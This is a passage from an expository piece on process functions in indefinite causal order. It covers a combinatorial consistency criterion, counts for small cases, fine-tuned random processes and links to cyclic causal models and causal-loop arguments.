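An equivalent criterion does not mention actions. It uses a list of what everyone receives for each combination of sent messages. The rule is a process function if and only if, for every two different entries in this list, some person receives the same message in both but sends different ones. No single way of acting can produce both entries, because it would require that person to respond to the same message in two different ways. In the ring, everyone receives 0 when all send 0 and everyone receives 1 when all send 1. Nobody receives the same message in both cases, so both can occur if everyone copies the message they receive. In the process of Alice, Bob and Carol, everyone receives 0 whether all send 0 or all send 1, and nobody can answer the same 0 with both 0 and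 1.

For three people and single bits, the list has eight entries, so a computer needs to check only 28 pairs. Of the more than 16 million possible rules, 744 are process functions. In 64 of these, as in the example, nobody receives a fixed message. For two people, there are only 12 process functions.

### Chance, and the link to cyclic causal models

A random rule can be consistent even when the rules it mixes are not. Suppose that a fair coin determines whether the ring passes every bit unchanged or reverses every bit. If all three people copy, the unchanged ring has two solutions, and the reversing ring has none because it contains three reversals. If one person reverses, the numbers are exchanged. If anyone always sends the same bit, each ring has one solution. The average number of solutions is therefore 1 whatever the people do, so the probabilities of the outcomes add up to 1. With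 a coin that lands heads 51% of the time, the average would be 1.02 for some actions and 0.98 for others. *Device-independent test of causal order and relations to fixed-points* (2015) calls such processes fine-tuned, because a tiny change in the probabilities makes them inconsistent. The coin also can't be an outside influence that is independent of what the people do, because it must have selected the unchanged ring when all three copy and the reversing ring when one of them reverses.

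Ferradini and colleagues point out the similarity to their own results in *Cyclic functional causal models beyond unique solvability with a graph separation theorem*. A process function together with the actions of the people in it is a cyclic causal model with exactly one solution. A consistent random process gives a model with one solution on average, in which case their probability rule needs no rescaling. A cyclic model has to meet this condition only for its own mechanisms, whereas a process has to meet it for every action anyone might take. They have not yet added interventions to their framework, but they suggest including both perfect interventions and those that replace a variable's mechanism without cutting the variable off from its parents.

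V. Vilasini and Roger Colbeck argued in 2022 that a ban on signals faster than light does not by itself rule out causal loops, at least in a spacetime with one dimension of space. Part of their argument is a model in which L is a random bit, A = L, B = A + C and C = L + B, where 1 + 1 counts as 0. B and C form a loop with two solutions for each value of L. If both solutions are equally likely, B is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever A is, and so is C, so working out A from the loop requires seeing both B and C.

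Process functions form a subset of the post-selected loops, so a laboratory can simulate them by discarding the runs that fail post-selection. Dourdent and colleagues leave open which physical mechanism, if any, would produce them without discarding runs, and name unusual spacetimes and devices with feedback as candidates.
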